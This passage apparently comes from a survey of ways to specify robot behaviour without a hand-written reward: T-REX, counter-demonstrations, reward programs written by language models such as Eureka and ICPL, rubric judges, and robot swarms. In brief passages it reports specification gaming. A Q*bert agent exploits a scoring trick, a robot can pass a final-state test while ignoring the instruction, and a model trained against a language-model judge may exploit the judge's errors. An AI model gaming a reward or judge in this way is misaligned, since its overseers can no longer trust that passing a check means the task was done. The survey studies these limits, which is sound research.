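*Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) uses demonstrations to address another problem. An expert's answer shows which segment is better, but not which steps made it better. The researchers found that a standard reward model gave nearly the same reward to every step of a segment. Once the better segment scores clearly higher in total, training does little to make the model distinguish between its steps.

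Their method, search-based preference weighting (SPW), compares each step of a segment with the most similar step in an expert demonstration. If the distance between the two is d, the weight of the step is proportional to

exp( −d / τ )

where a smaller τ concentrates the weight on fewer steps. In a segment of three steps with distances 0.1, 1 and 2, and τ = 0.7, the steps receive 74%, 21% and 5% of the weight. The program multiplies the predicted reward of each step by its weight, adds up the results, and puts the totals into the Bradley-Terry formula.

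Gao and colleagues tested SPW on eight simulated tasks for a robot arm, with one demonstration, 200 simulated answers and a fixed set of recorded runs. The average success rate was 69%, compared with 42% for the standard reward model without a demonstration. The largest improvement was on a sweeping task, from 23% to 75%. On a box-closing task, the success rate rose from 2% to 41%. It was 56% when people gave the 200 answers.

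Imitating the demonstration first and then learning from comparisons, as Ibarz and colleagues had done, brought no significant benefit here. This may be because the agent learned from recorded runs and did not have to explore, whereas the demonstrations in the Atari games had helped most with exploration.

The single demonstration in these tests came from a policy trained on the true reward. SPW therefore suits an expert who can do the task well once and doesn't want to repeat it. Nobody tested it with a clumsy demonstration, which would probably put the weight on the wrong steps.

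### Going beyond the best run

Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward under which the demonstrator appears nearly optimal, so if she is bad at the task, the agent will be too. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, look instead for a reward that explains why some runs are better than others. Suppose a robot covers 1, 2 and 3 metres in three runs, and a person ranks them in that order from worst to best. A reward for forward speed explains the ranking, and a run of 10 metres would score higher than all three under this reward.

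Their algorithm, T-REX (trajectory-ranked reward extrapolation), works as follows:

1. Someone ranks a set of runs, usually about a dozen, from worst to best.
2. The program cuts short pieces from pairs of runs and labels the piece from the higher-ranked run as the better one.
3. It fits a neural network that gives a reward to each state, using the Bradley-Terry formula.
4. An agent learns a policy from this reward by ordinary reinforcement learning.

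Twelve runs make 66 pairs, from which T-REX can cut thousands of pairs of shorter pieces. It labels each pair of pieces according to which run ranked higher, so some labels are wrong, because a bad run may contain good moments. In most of the games, T-REX therefore never pairs a piece from the better run with a piece from a later stage of the worse run. This also encourages a reward that increases as the game progresses. The person does nothing more after ranking the runs, and T-REX needs only a record of what happened in each run, without the actions.

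| Task | Best ranked run | T-REX |
|---|---|---|
| Cheetah, distance covered (worst set of runs) | 12.5 | 46.9 |
| Hopper, distance covered (worst set of runs) | 3.7 | 15.1 |
| Ant, distance covered (better set of runs) | 54.6 | 7.3 |
| Breakout, score | 32 | 221 |
| Q*bert, score | 800 | 32,346 |
| Pong, score | −6 | −2 |
| Hero, score | 13,235 | 0 |

T-REX beat the best of its ranked demonstrations in seven of eight Atari games and at least doubled that demonstration's score in four. T-REX's scores are averages for the best of three training runs, so they somewhat overstate its typical performance.

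Extrapolation works only if the difference between bad and mediocre runs is also the difference between mediocre and good ones. In the worst set of cheetah runs, the cheetah had not yet learned to stand, so T-REX taught it to crawl faster. It went almost four times as far as in those runs, but a cheetah trained on the true reward went four times further than that. In Pong, the learned reward was higher for long games without a clear winner. T-REX also failed in Hero, where the player must get through a maze while blowing up walls, rescuing people and fighting enemies.

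In Q*bert, the learned reward predicted scores poorly, but the agent found a repeatable way to earn points by luring an enemy off the edge of the board. None of the ranked runs contained this trick. A high final score therefore does not prove that the learned reward reflects the ranking.

Brown and colleagues also trained T-REX on runs by human beginners, ranked by their true scores. It beat the best beginner in three of five games. In the other two, which are maze games like Hero, it scored nothing in Montezuma's Revenge and less than half the best beginner's score in Ms Pacman.

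When crowd workers ranked the original runs instead, their majority answer was correct for 59% to 88% of pairs, depending on the game. T-REX still beat the best run in five of eight games. In Enduro, where the workers were least accurate, the score fell from 587 to almost zero. The workers had only a brief description of each game and had not played the recorded runs, so an expert would probably do better.

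T-REX can learn from poor runs if there are visible differences between them. The ranked runs in the main experiments came from an agent at different stages of learning from the true reward, when it was usually still bad at the task but improving. In Enduro, Brown and colleagues had to skip the first 3,000 or so training updates because the agent scored nothing before then. If nobody can write the reward, no agent can be trained on it to produce such runs. The expert could instead rank attempts by people who are learning the task, or the agent's own early attempts if some of them show a little progress.

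### Examples of the finished outcome

A person who cannot give even a poor demonstration may still know what the end result should look like. She could photograph a tidy room or move a robot arm into the required position by hand. Some swarm robotics researchers similarly use the robots' final positions as demonstrations.

The simplest way to learn from such examples is to train a classifier, a program that distinguishes successful states from others, and use its output as a reward. But then the agent may get no guidance until it is close to success. *Recursive classification of examples*, the algorithm in *Replacing Rewards with Examples* (2021), instead trains the classifier to predict whether the agent will succeed later. For each success example, the target prediction is 1. For any other step, it is

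y = γw / (1 + γw)

where γ is the discount factor and w is the odds of success that the classifier currently predicts for the next step. A probability of 0.8 corresponds to odds of 4, since success is four times as likely as failure. With γ = 0.9, the odds one step earlier should be 3.6, which is a probability of 0.78, and one step before that they should be 3.24. The prediction therefore declines gradually with distance from success, and the policy learns to choose actions that raise it.

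The examples do not determine how the agent should reach the outcome. A photograph of a correctly parked car does not show whether it crossed a flower bed on the way. Since the odds fall with every step, the learner takes the shortest route, even if it crosses the flower bed. Similarly, a patient who is free of cancer after twelve months may have had a mild treatment or a harsh one. The examples alone don't show which way of reaching the outcome the person prefers, but she can still compare attempts that reach it.

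Some behaviours have no distinctive outcome. After a backflip, the simulated hopper stands on its foot as it did before, so a picture taken then looks the same as a picture of a hopper that never moved.

### Learning from a falling bicycle

*Anti Imitation-Based Policy Learning* (Sebag, Akrour and colleagues, 2016) uses demonstrations of what the agent should not do. Many good situations deteriorate if left alone, so a person who can set one up can let the robot act at random or do nothing, and record the decline.

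The value of a state, written V*(s), is the return the agent can still expect from there if it makes the best possible decisions. A counter-demonstration is a sequence of states s₁, s₂, …, s_T whose values decrease:

V*(s₁) > V*(s₂) > … > V*(s_T)

(The slides for the conference talk, *AIPOL* (2016), print this inequality the wrong way round.)

Nobody knows the actual values, but the program can learn a score U that decreases along the same run. For every pair of moments t and t′, with t before t′, it tries to satisfy

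U(s_t) ≥ U(s_t′) + 1

As in PPL, the program minimises the sum of all shortfalls plus a penalty that keeps U simple. PPL used whole attempts ranked by the expert, but here the program uses the states within a run, ranked by time, so the person doesn't have to answer any questions.

Suppose a bicycle starts upright, and random steering tilts it to 4 degrees and then 12. Let U depend only on the tilt and fall by k for each degree. The three pairs of states require 4k, 8k and 12k to be at least 1, so the smallest suitable k is 0.25. The three states then score 0, −1 and −3.

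To ride the bicycle, the program needs a model of how each action changes the state. At a tilt of 4 degrees, the model might predict that leaning left reduces the tilt to 3 degrees and leaning right increases it to 5. These states score −0.75 and −1.25, so the program leans left. It doesn't need a plan for the whole ride or a reward, because it can move to the best-scoring state within reach.

The simulated bicycle in the experiments has four state variables: the angles of the handlebar and the frame, and how fast each is changing. With random actions it falls after about 200 steps on average, and the goal is to keep it upright for 30,000. An action affects the angles only after two steps, so the program looks two steps ahead.

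In the bicycle task, a single five-step counter-demonstration starting from the balanced position was enough in all 100 trials. When the runs started from random positions, the program needed 20 of them, each five steps long. Programming by Feedback, by Akrour and colleagues, needed about 15 comparisons for the same task. With counter-demonstrations, the person only has to know that careless riding makes the bicycle fall.

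Without a model of the actions, the program also ranks actions. It records random moves and compares pairs that start from similar states. The action that improved U more should receive the higher score. With 5,000 comparisons, the program rode the bicycle as well as it had with the model.

The same method swung a pendulum up to its highest point in three seconds and kept it there, using a model of the actions and one counter-demonstration of 1,000 steps. The result depended on how widely the program generalised from each recorded state. The pendulum never reached the top if the program generalised too little, and it arrived too fast and fell down the other side if the program generalised too much.

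### How much the policy can lose

If U ranks all states in the same order as V*, and each action has only one possible result, choosing the highest-scoring next state is optimal, whatever the actual values of U. When chance affects the results, the order alone is not enough, because the program has to weigh likely results against unlikely ones.

Mayeur, Akrour and Sebag (2014), in *Direct Value Learning*, prove a limit on the loss under three conditions:

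- U puts the states in the same order as V*.
- V* is smooth and changes by less than M for each unit of distance between two states.
- Chance never moves the agent as far as c from the average next state.

The program scores the average next state for each action and takes the action with the highest score. Using the average state can make each action's score wrong by up to Mc. In the worst case, the chosen action's score is Mc too high and the best action's score is Mc too low, so the chosen action's expected value is at most 2Mc below the best action's. If M is 10 and c is 0.01, for example, the difference is at most 0.2. If the best action is more than 2Mc better than all the others, the program always chooses it.

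This limit applies to a single decision, so losses may add up over a long run. The most demanding condition is that the states are in the right order, which nobody can check without knowing V*. Mayeur and colleagues point out that in practice the order only has to be right near good runs.

The 2016 paper allows for noise without a fixed limit, such as normally distributed noise, and concludes that the policy loses nothing if

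2L < mβ

where L is the steepness of U, m is the margin by which the best action beats the others according to U, and β is larger when the noise is smaller. But whether this condition holds depends on the units of measurement. If the designer expresses the state in units ten times as large, L becomes ten times as large and β a hundred times, so the condition is easier to meet although the bicycle has not changed. The 2014 limit does not have this problem.

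### A robot that learns to follow another

The idea comes from an earlier paper with the same main title, *Direct Value Learning*, in which Meunier, Deguchi and colleagues taught a real wheeled robot to follow another around a cluttered laboratory. They placed the follower behind the leader and let both drive straight ahead. Because no two robots drive in exactly the same direction, the follower always lost the leader, after about 53 time steps on average.

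They recorded eleven such runs of 128 steps, each about a minute long. The program reduced each camera image to 4,800 counts of visual details in small blocks of the picture. It then learned a score that decreased over time, without any description of what the other robot looked like.

With no simulator or accurate model of the robot's movements, the program shifted the latest picture to approximate what the robot would have seen if it had turned differently. For a right turn, it shifted the picture to the left. It then worked out which action would have been best a moment earlier and took that action next.

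In the tests, the leader steered around obstacles, so it turned much more sharply than in the recorded runs. The follower kept up for more than 60 steps in about 40% of the trials. This is encouraging but hard to interpret, because Meunier and colleagues report no comparison with a follower that drove straight ahead behind the same leader.

The ranking method worked better than one that tried to predict the exact time step from each picture. Some runs went wrong much sooner than others, so pictures from the same time step could show very different situations. The ranking method compares pictures only within a run, so the runs don't all have to deteriorate at the same speed.

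This method comes closest of any in this section to what the swarm expert needs. Meunier and colleagues used real robots without a reward, a good demonstration or a simulator, but they knew exactly what a good situation looked like and could set it up by hand.

### When things do not get worse

Sebag and colleagues found a clear failure with the mountain car when friction was low. For the counter-demonstration, they put the car at the top of the mountain and let it roll down in neutral. With moderate friction, the resulting policy reached the top faster than one from SARSA, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that learned from a reward. With little friction, SARSA did better. A car that loses no energy rolling down can roll back up to the same height on the other side, so its later states are not really worse than its earlier ones, but the program still learns to avoid them.

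Random actions can also be harmless because the goal is stable. A robot that has to stay inside a narrow pen can move at random without ever getting out, so the recorded run contains no deterioration to learn from. In other tasks, random actions sometimes improve the state. A wobbling bicycle may briefly straighten up, and the program then learns from a few false rankings. It can tolerate some of these because it minimises the total shortfall and does not require every ranking to be satisfied.

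Sebag and colleagues consider the most important limitation to be tasks that are hard to reverse. For example, in a counter-demonstration, a robot might drive off the edge of a platform, land on the floor below and wander over to a ramp on the far side. The spot below the edge comes before the foot of the ramp, so it gets a higher score, but the ramp is the only way back up. A robot that always moves to a better-scoring state will leave the ramp and wait below the edge.

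The method also needs suitable starting states. The bicycle could start from random positions because careless riding makes it fall from almost anywhere, and the task only requires it to stay upright. Random starts would be much less useful for the mountain car. A car that starts halfway up and rolls into the valley never visits the top, so the program has to extrapolate to states above the highest one in its records.

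A person can set up a good starting state only if the goal is a state she recognises and can create. She can balance a bicycle or put one robot behind another. But a backflip or a power loop is a movement, and no single position in it is the goal. If she held the hopper upside down in mid-air and let go, the recording would show it falling to the ground, which is also how a successful backflip ends.

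## Short instructions in ordinary language

Some behaviours that nobody can demonstrate are easy to describe in a few words. For example, a person cannot steer a simulated hopper through a backflip, but she can ask for one. An instruction is a short statement in ordinary language that says what a person wants, such as "drive to the treasure without touching the walls".

Unlike a reward function, an instruction contains no numbers, so an interpreter (now usually a large language model) has to supply the scoring. For example, the instruction doesn't specify how many points a robot loses for scraping a wall, or whether stopping a metre from the treasure is better than never leaving the start.

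Unlike a comparison, an instruction can come before the agent has attempted anything. The interpreter also has knowledge from its training, for example that people walk upright, which the expert would otherwise have to convey one answer at a time.

| What the interpreter receives with the instruction | What it produces |
|---|---|
| The names of the simulator's variables | A program that computes a reward at every step |
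| Pictures of the agent's attempts | A rating of one attempt, or a choice between two |
| The recorded states and actions of two attempts | An answer to the question which is better |

### A language model writes the reward

*Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) set the pattern for most later work on machine-written rewards. In each round, GPT-4 writes 16 reward programs, each of which adds up several components, such as one for speed and one for smoothness. Eureka trains a policy with each program and scores it with a fitness function, the benchmark's own measure of success. For the next round, GPT-4 revises the best program using a log of how each component changed during training.

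Each search lasts five rounds, and Ma and colleagues ran five searches per task, so one description could lead to 400 trained policies. The log shows which reward components the policy increased, and GPT-4 can rescale or replace any that hardly changed. When Ma and colleagues gave GPT-4 only the fitness score, without the log, the average result on one of their two benchmarks fell by 28.6%.

On 24 of 29 simulated tasks (83%), Eureka's rewards did at least as well as those written by the benchmarks' designers. The abstract describes all 24 as wins, but the results section includes ties in that figure. Most of the better rewards had little in common with the designers' rewards, and a few tended to be high where the designers' were low.

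Ma and colleagues also started some searches from the designers' reward instead of from scratch. These searches gave better results than either the designers or Eureka alone, even where the designers' reward was poor. Ma and colleagues suggest that people usually know which variables matter but are less good at combining them into a reward. The participants in Booth and colleagues' grid world had the same difficulty.

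Eureka revises only the best program of the latest round, so one bad round can undo earlier progress. Later systems keep more of the history. *RF-Agent* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) arranges all the programs in a tree, and each revision branches off from the program it changes. It splits its search between the best branches and those it has rarely tried. On hard tasks almost every early program scores close to zero, so the language model also estimates how likely each one is to produce an expert policy.

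*R²E* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the five best reward programs found so far and gives the language model three roles: writing unusual rewards, cautiously repairing the best one, and combining two good ones. The paper compares four systems on six tasks, all using the same language model. Scores are scaled so that a policy trained on the bare measure of success gets 0 and one trained on the designers' reward gets 1.

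| System | Average over six tasks | Average without the cabinet task |
|---|---|---|
| Eureka | 1.46 | 1.13 |
| REvolve | 1.85 | 1.19 |
| RF-Agent | 2.15 | 1.26 |
| R²E | 2.49 | 1.36 |

Most of the difference comes from one task, in which a robot arm opens a cabinet. The designers' reward did so badly there that R²E counts as eight times as good. The second column, calculated from the scores for each task, leaves it out. The order stays the same, but the advantage over Eureka shrinks to about a fifth. (The scores for each task also give REvolve an average of 1.97 rather than the published 1.85.)

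*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, an independent comparison of six published systems with equal amounts of policy training, found even smaller differences. REvolve was the strongest overall, and the others were hard to tell apart. The paper also tested 30 individual design choices, of which only four clearly helped. These were simple, such as summarising the feedback and keeping the policy from the moment in training when it earned the most reward. Improvements shrank in later rounds, probably because the language model mostly adjusted the weights of existing components.

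Eureka's loop is still used, now with a newer model. *Agentic Robot Creation through Generation, Verification, and Revision* (2026) runs it as a baseline with GPT-6 Astra, though with only two rounds of two candidates.

### Is it still a hand-designed reward?

All these systems search for the reward function R that maximises

F(policy trained with R)

where F is the fitness function. The language model writes R, but a person has already written F. For the 20 two-handed tasks in Ma and colleagues' study, F was 1 if the robot completed the task and 0 otherwise. Like the treasure reward, this is easy to write but sparse. Eureka therefore automates shaping. It doesn't help a person who cannot define success in the first place.

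People also wrote the simulator and chose its variables. If the code contains a variable for the distance between fingertip and object, the language model can reward the hand for getting closer. An expert with a new robot and no simulator would have to provide all of this herself.

*When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) lists other forms of evaluation: human feedback for Text2Reward and tests on a real robot for DrEureka.

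Ma and colleagues acknowledge that many open-ended tasks may have no fitness function, and that an available one may not fully match what people want. In one experiment, a person therefore wrote comments on how a simulated humanoid was running, and these replaced the automatic log. Twenty other people compared the result with Eureka's best policy. A large majority preferred the humanoid trained with comments, which ran a little more slowly but more steadily.

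### A person chooses between the videos

In-context preference learning (ICPL) replaces the fitness function with a person's choices. Yu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *ICPL*, describe the following loop:

1. A language model receives the task description and the simulator's code, and writes six reward functions that run without errors.
2. Reinforcement learning trains a policy with each, and the program records a video of each policy.
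3. A person picks the best and the worst video.
4. The language model receives the two corresponding reward functions, the values of their components during training, and a summary of how the winners have changed from round to round. It then writes six new ones.

After five rounds, the person picks the best of the five winners. The language model's weights never change, because it learns only from the text in its prompt (its context), which gives the method its name.

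Choosing the best of six videos takes five comparisons, and finding the worst of the remaining five takes four. Five rounds therefore take 45 comparisons, and the final choice takes four more, for a total of 49. There are 30 ways to pick a best and a worst video from six, so the whole session has about 120 million possible outcomes and can provide at most about 27 bits of information. A reward program with several components and weights contains much more information than that, so the rest has to come from the language model.

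Yu and colleagues tested ICPL on nine simulated tasks, with a simulated expert that chose according to the benchmark's score. They compared it with Preference PPO, PEBBLE and SURF, which learn a reward model from comparisons without a description of the task. The table shows results for three of the tasks. Higher scores are better, and each figure is the best of five experiments.

| Method | Ant running | Humanoid running | Robot hand turning an object |
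|---|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE, 49 answers | 5.99 | 3.67 | 0.26 |
| PEBBLE, 1,500 answers | 9.36 | 4.08 | 0.25 |
| PEBBLE, 15,000 answers | 8.54 | 6.16 | 0.25 |
| Language model alone, no answers | 9.35 | 8.31 | 9.48 |
| ICPL, 49 simulated answers | 12.04 | 9.23 | 13.23 |
| ICPL, human answers | 11.14 | 8.39 | 10.74 |

All the methods scored the same on the two easiest tasks. On the other seven, ICPL with 49 answers beat all three baselines with 1,500, so Yu and colleagues conclude that it reduces human effort at least 30-fold. ICPL also beat the baselines when they had 15,000 answers.

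Most of this saving comes from what the language model had already learned. To check this, Yu and colleagues had it write 30 reward functions per experiment without any feedback. On all seven harder tasks, the best of these beat every baseline given 15,000 answers. They picked the best one using the benchmark's score; without a score, a person would still have needed 29 comparisons to choose from 30 videos. Feedback clearly improved results on the ant and the robot hand shown in the table, but helped very little on several other tasks.

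Each answer also takes longer to obtain than in earlier methods, because the person waits several hours while six new policies train. In the human trial, an experiment lasted two to three days.

### The human trial of ICPL

Five volunteers who had no experience with the tasks judged videos for five of them. Yu and colleagues left out three tasks that the language model had solved without feedback. They also left out a task in which a robot dog had to follow random commands, because people could not tell from the video whether it was obeying.

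Scores were about 18% higher on average with human answers than without feedback. More than half of this average comes from a quadcopter task whose scores are so close to zero that a small change is a large percentage gain. On the humanoid and a second robot hand, the gain was only about 1%.

Some of the improvement may also come from a newer model. The human trial used GPT-4o, but the scores without feedback are those Yu and colleagues report for the simulated experiments, which used the older GPT-4.

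*ICPL* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, describes one volunteer who was choosing the fastest humanoid. In the first round, the volunteer correctly rejected two robots that mostly spun on the spot. But the remaining robots ran in slightly different directions, which made their speeds hard to compare, and the volunteer chose one with a true score of 4.5 over one with 5.9. The next four choices scored 6.1, 6.8, 6.4 and 7.0. Like the researchers' mistake with the e-puck, this error set the training back somewhat but did not ruin it.

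### Judging pictures against the instruction

A vision-language model, which takes both pictures and text as input, can replace the person who watches the videos. In a system called RDA, a language model writes the reward programs, as in Eureka. A vision-language model then receives the instruction and pictures taken at regular intervals during a run, and rates how fully the robot completed the task. RDA keeps the program whose policy gets the highest rating, so it needs neither a fitness function nor a human judge.

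*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* reports that RDA was less consistent on patient-care and humanoid tasks than on simpler ones. The paper suggests that consistency depends on what a picture can show. A picture can show whether a robot has pressed a button, but not necessarily whether it has washed a patient properly.

They then improved RDA by changing one design choice at a time on four tasks. Their version gives the judge numerical values from the simulator as well as pictures, and feedback on each part of the task. Over 21 tasks, it ranked above RDA and every earlier system that used the benchmark's score, except REvolve. It did even better when the benchmark's reward was used instead of the judge to choose between programs. The simulator values make the judge less dependent on the camera, but someone has to know which values matter.

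Another, more basic failure was that the vision-language model rated videos in which the camera angle hid the outcome of the task. The researchers noticed this only when they watched the videos themselves, and they had to record them again from other angles.

A vision-language model can also compare picture sequences from two runs and pick the better run. But pictures leave out the robot's actions, so the model may miss how smoothly or cautiously the robot moved. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) raise this objection in *PrefCLM* and use the recorded states and actions instead.

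### Language models that answer the comparisons

PrefCLM does not ask a language model about each pair of runs. The models write scoring programs once, and the programs then answer thousands of comparisons:

1. Ten copies of a language model each receive the task description and the names of the states and actions. Each writes a program that scores a whole segment.
2. If an expert is available, she compares 15 pairs of segments, and the system discards programs that disagree with her too much.
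3. The remaining programs score both segments of every new pair.
4. The system combines their scores into one answer, and PEBBLE learns a reward model from the answers.

The ten programs differ in their criteria and weights. To combine them, PrefCLM uses Dempster-Shafer theory, a method for pooling uncertain evidence. It first divides each program's two scores by their sum, so that they add up to 1. If p and q are the resulting shares, the program counts as undecided to the extent

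u = 0.3 × (1 − |p − q|)

and the rest of its belief is split between the two segments in the proportion p to q.

Suppose one program gives the first segment 8 points and the second 2, while two others each give 4.5 and 5.5. A majority vote would choose the second segment. For the first program, p is 0.8 and u is 0.12, so it assigns 70% of its belief to the first segment and 18% to the second. The other two each assign 33% to the first and 40% to the second, with 27% undecided. The system multiplies the beliefs together, drops the contradictory combinations and rescales the rest. The result is 68% for the first segment and 30% for the second, because the first program's large score difference outweighs the two small ones.

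In tests on two tasks, this worked better than majority voting. One weakness is that a program's confidence depends on where its scale starts. If the first program added 100 points to every segment, its scores would become 108 and 102, which would count as almost no preference.

The filter in the second step can also pass a program that always chooses the second segment. It writes the expert's answers and the program's answers as lists, with 0 for the first segment and 1 for the second, and computes the cosine of the angle between them. If the expert chose the second segment half the time, this program would score about 0.7, above the thresholds of 0.5 and 0.6.

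Wang and colleagues compared PrefCLM with a simulated expert that used the benchmark's reward. Both gave between 600 and 5,000 answers, depending on the task. PrefCLM did about as well on most of the six tasks and better on two, pressing a button and unlocking a door. On a running task it scored somewhat lower, but the cheetah trained with PrefCLM ran on both legs, while the one trained with the simulated expert hopped on its back leg. Using ten programs instead of one improved the results, but twenty were hardly better than ten.

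The programs score whole segments, so their scores can depend on what happened earlier, as the patrol task requires. But PEBBLE then fits a reward for single steps to the programs' outputs, so it may lose some of this advantage.

In a study with a real robot arm, ten people described how they would like it to feed them with a spoon. They watched the arm and commented three times during training, and the language models revised their programs after each round. The participants were more satisfied with the result than with a standard policy or one adapted by a single language model. The arm had already learned from the benchmark's reward how to reach the mouth, so the study shows only that instructions can adjust an existing behaviour.

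### Principles and rubrics for language models

Developers of language models have a similar problem, since nobody can write a formula for a harmless or helpful answer. Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, replaces human judgments about harm with a short list of written principles, though people still compared answers for helpfulness. A model first criticises and rewrites its own answers using a principle, and learns from the rewritten versions. Then it compares pairs of answers according to the principles. A reward model learns from these comparisons, as in Christiano and colleagues' method, and reinforcement learning trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

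A rubric breaks the instruction down into criteria that a judge, usually another language model, scores separately. *CODESKILL* (2026) uses one to train a model that writes "skills", reusable pieces of guidance for programs that write code. The judge scores each skill on criteria such as whether it is specific, reusable and easy to act on. But a skill can look good on paper and make no difference, so the reward for a new skill is

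R = λQ + A × E

where Q is the rubric score, E is how much better the coding program does with the skill than without it, and A measures whether it actually followed the skill. The number λ sets the weight of the rubric.

Suppose λ is 0.5. If the coding program does not follow a polished skill with a rubric score of 0.9 (A = 0), that skill receives a reward of 0.45. If the program follows a plainer skill with a score of 0.6 (A = 1) and its performance improves by 0.5 as a result, the plainer skill receives 0.8. Without the second term, the polished skill would receive the higher reward.

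The person therefore has to choose criteria and a weight, much like a designer who shapes a reward. Each criterion is easier to write than a formula because the judge interprets it. The second term is available only because a computer can check whether code works. A rubric for a backflip or a medical conversation would rely much more on the judge, and a model trained against a judge may learn to exploit the judge's mistakes.

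### When an instruction has more than one reading

The best example of an ambiguous instruction comes from the ICPL study, in which two volunteers tried to make a humanoid "jump like a real human". Many of the language model's rewards led to what Yu and colleagues call a leg-lift jump, in which the robot raised one leg, pushed off with the other and briefly left the ground. This meets the simplest definition of a jump and would have scored well on a fitness function that measured height.

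In the first round of one trial, the volunteer rejected the leg-lift jump and chose a robot that seemed to be trying to jump with both legs, although it never got off the ground. By the fifth and sixth rounds, the humanoid bent both legs, lowered its upper body and jumped. Seventeen of 20 other people preferred this jump to the best video produced without feedback.

This is direct evidence that comparisons can correct an interpreter's reading of an instruction. The person could recognise that a failed attempt was promising, when a simple measure of success would have scored it at zero. However, the vote was between only two videos, so it doesn't show how often such corrections succeed.

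With the steadier runner in Ma and colleagues' study and the feeding robot, people also corrected an interpreter, but in words. Someone might say, for instance, that the spoon's path is too direct for their taste. Such a comment identifies what is wrong, so the language model doesn't have to infer which of many differences mattered, as it does with a comparison. For this reason, Yu and colleagues' earlier version suggests asking people to explain their choices.

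Automatic checks often miss a robot's misreading of an instruction. *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026) points out that passing a test of the final state doesn't show that the robot followed the instruction. A robot told to carry a full cup to the table slowly could rush without spilling and still pass a test of where the cup ends up.

An interpreter may also have too little information about the task. *ERFSL* (2026) describes a system for tasks with several competing goals, and warns that the first version of the code may be wrong because the language model lacks information about the environment. The model therefore writes one reward component for each requirement, and the system tests each component separately. If the description omits a variable that the reward needs, the model can make up a name for it and prompt the user to fill in the rest. This fills some gaps, but only if the user knows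 the answer.

Other systems mainly check that the code runs. For example, the system in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) sends a program back for repair if it crashes or returns output of the wrong type or shape. A reward can pass these tests and still make the robot do the wrong thing.

It is hard to say how well the methods would work on an unfamiliar task, because none of these experiments tested a behaviour that people had never described. Ma and colleagues argue that GPT-4's training data probably contained little about their benchmarks, which appeared around or after September 2021, when the data ends. Newer models' training data may well include the designers' reward functions, which are public. But even a new benchmark mostly contains familiar activities such as running, catching and opening doors. An instruction to a robot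 swarm is closer to an unfamiliar task, because it describes the group while the code has to run on each robot.

Comparisons correct a misreading only if the person can see it. The robot that pressed dangerously hard while scratching a patient's itch might look gentle on video, and the volunteers could not have judged the robot dog at all. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, raters' views on whether a robot had completed its task had a correlation of 0.78 with the benchmark's score for simple arm movements, but only 0.36 for patient care. Some of the disagreement may come from flaws in the benchmark, but the researchers point out that a viewer cannot see contact forces.

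The candidates also have to differ in how they interpret the instruction. If all six reward functions rest on the same misreading, the person can only choose the least bad video, and the labels "best" and "worst" give the language model no information about the correct reading. In an earlier version of their paper, Yu and colleagues report that ICPL's results depend on how varied the first six reward functions are, and that this variety comes entirely from the language model.

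## Robot swarms as the hard case

A robot swarm has no central control. Each robot senses only its immediate surroundings and reacts to them, and the group's behaviour emerges from these local reactions. Watching a working swarm doesn't reveal how to program one, because observers can see the group's behaviour without knowing which individual rules produce it (*MinionsLLM*, 2025).

This gap between the group and its members affects comparisons and instructions as well as rewards and demonstrations. For example, when an expert prefers one run of the swarm to another, her answer does not show which robots made the preferred run better.

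### From individual rules to group behaviour

*Optimizing collective fieldtaxis of swarming agents through reinforcement learning* (Palmer and Yaida, 2017) gives a small example based on golden shiners, fish that prefer dark water. A single shiner cannot sense which way the light fades, but a school finds the shade. In the model, each of 16 agents turns away from any neighbour closer than 1 unit. If no neighbour is that close, it lines up with neighbours less than r_o away and heads towards those between r_o and r_a. It also moves more slowly in darker areas.

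None of these rules uses the direction of the shade. But agents on the darker side of the group fall behind, and the others turn towards them because they try to stay close and aligned. Whether this works depends on the two distances, and it is hard to tell from the rules which values will work. With r_o = 2.06 and r_a = 2.20, the group heads for the darkest spot, but with r_o = 1.70 and r_a = 2.00, it wanders.

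Palmer and Yaida found the good values by rewarding the group for how far the average light on its agents fell within 20 units of time. In each training session, a program tried three nearby pairs of distances and shifted the values toward a higher reward. After a million sessions, searches from two different starting points had reached the same pair.

The best pair of distances depends on details of the reward. Distances of 2.10 and 2.25 are slightly worse over 20 units of time but slightly better after about 45. The best distances also change when the group grows from 16 agents to 32 or 64, although those for 16 still work fairly well.

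A reward for the group was therefore enough to find the individual rule. However, Palmer and Yaida already knew what form the rule should take and had only two numbers left to find. They also had a simulator fast enough to run a million sessions.

### Writing a score for the whole swarm

Swarm engineers use the same approach for more complicated behaviour. *Designing robot swarms* (Garzón Ramos and Hauert, 2024) describes the older way of working as a series of puzzles. Researchers picked one collective behaviour, such as gathering or dividing up work, and looked for rules that would produce it. Each puzzle took time and expertise to solve, and its solution did not solve the next one.

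In automatic design, an engineer instead writes an objective function, a formula that scores the whole group's performance. A program then searches for a controller, the swarm researchers' term for a robot's policy, by testing many candidates in a simulator. The engineer installs the best one on the real robots. *Show me what you want* (Gharbi, Kuckling and colleagues, 2023) gives the objective functions for four 180-second missions used in earlier research.

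| Mission | What the robots should do | Objective function |
|---|---|---|
| Homing | Gather in a black circle | Number of robots in the circle at the end |
| Aggregation with ambient cues | Gather quickly in a black circle, with a white circle and a light as landmarks | Number of robots in the black circle, added up over the whole run |
| Shelter | Gather quickly in a small white area with walls on three sides | Number of robots in the shelter, added up over the whole run |
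| Coverage | Spread out but stay off three black circles | 250 minus the average distance from a point in the arena to the nearest robot outside the circles, at the end |

The first two formulas look similar but can favour different swarms. Suppose all 20 robots of one swarm are in the circle for the last 10 seconds, while another swarm keeps 15 of its robots there for the last two minutes. The first swarm scores higher on homing, 20 to 15. If the second formula counts the robots once a second, it gives the first swarm 200 points and the other 1,800.

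Gharbi and colleagues compare two programs that search for controllers. EvoStick evolves a neural network that turns sensor readings into wheel speeds. Chocolate assembles a controller from modules, some for behaviours and some for the conditions under which a robot switches between them. Researchers wrote these modules by hand once, and Chocolate can reuse them for any mission that suits the robots.

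The main argument for automatic design is that nobody has a general method for deriving individual rules from a group goal, because the robots interact in too many unpredictable ways. A search does not need such a method, since the simulator computes the results of the interactions. The engineer does not have to intervene after specifying the mission, and the same program can design a swarm for the next one.

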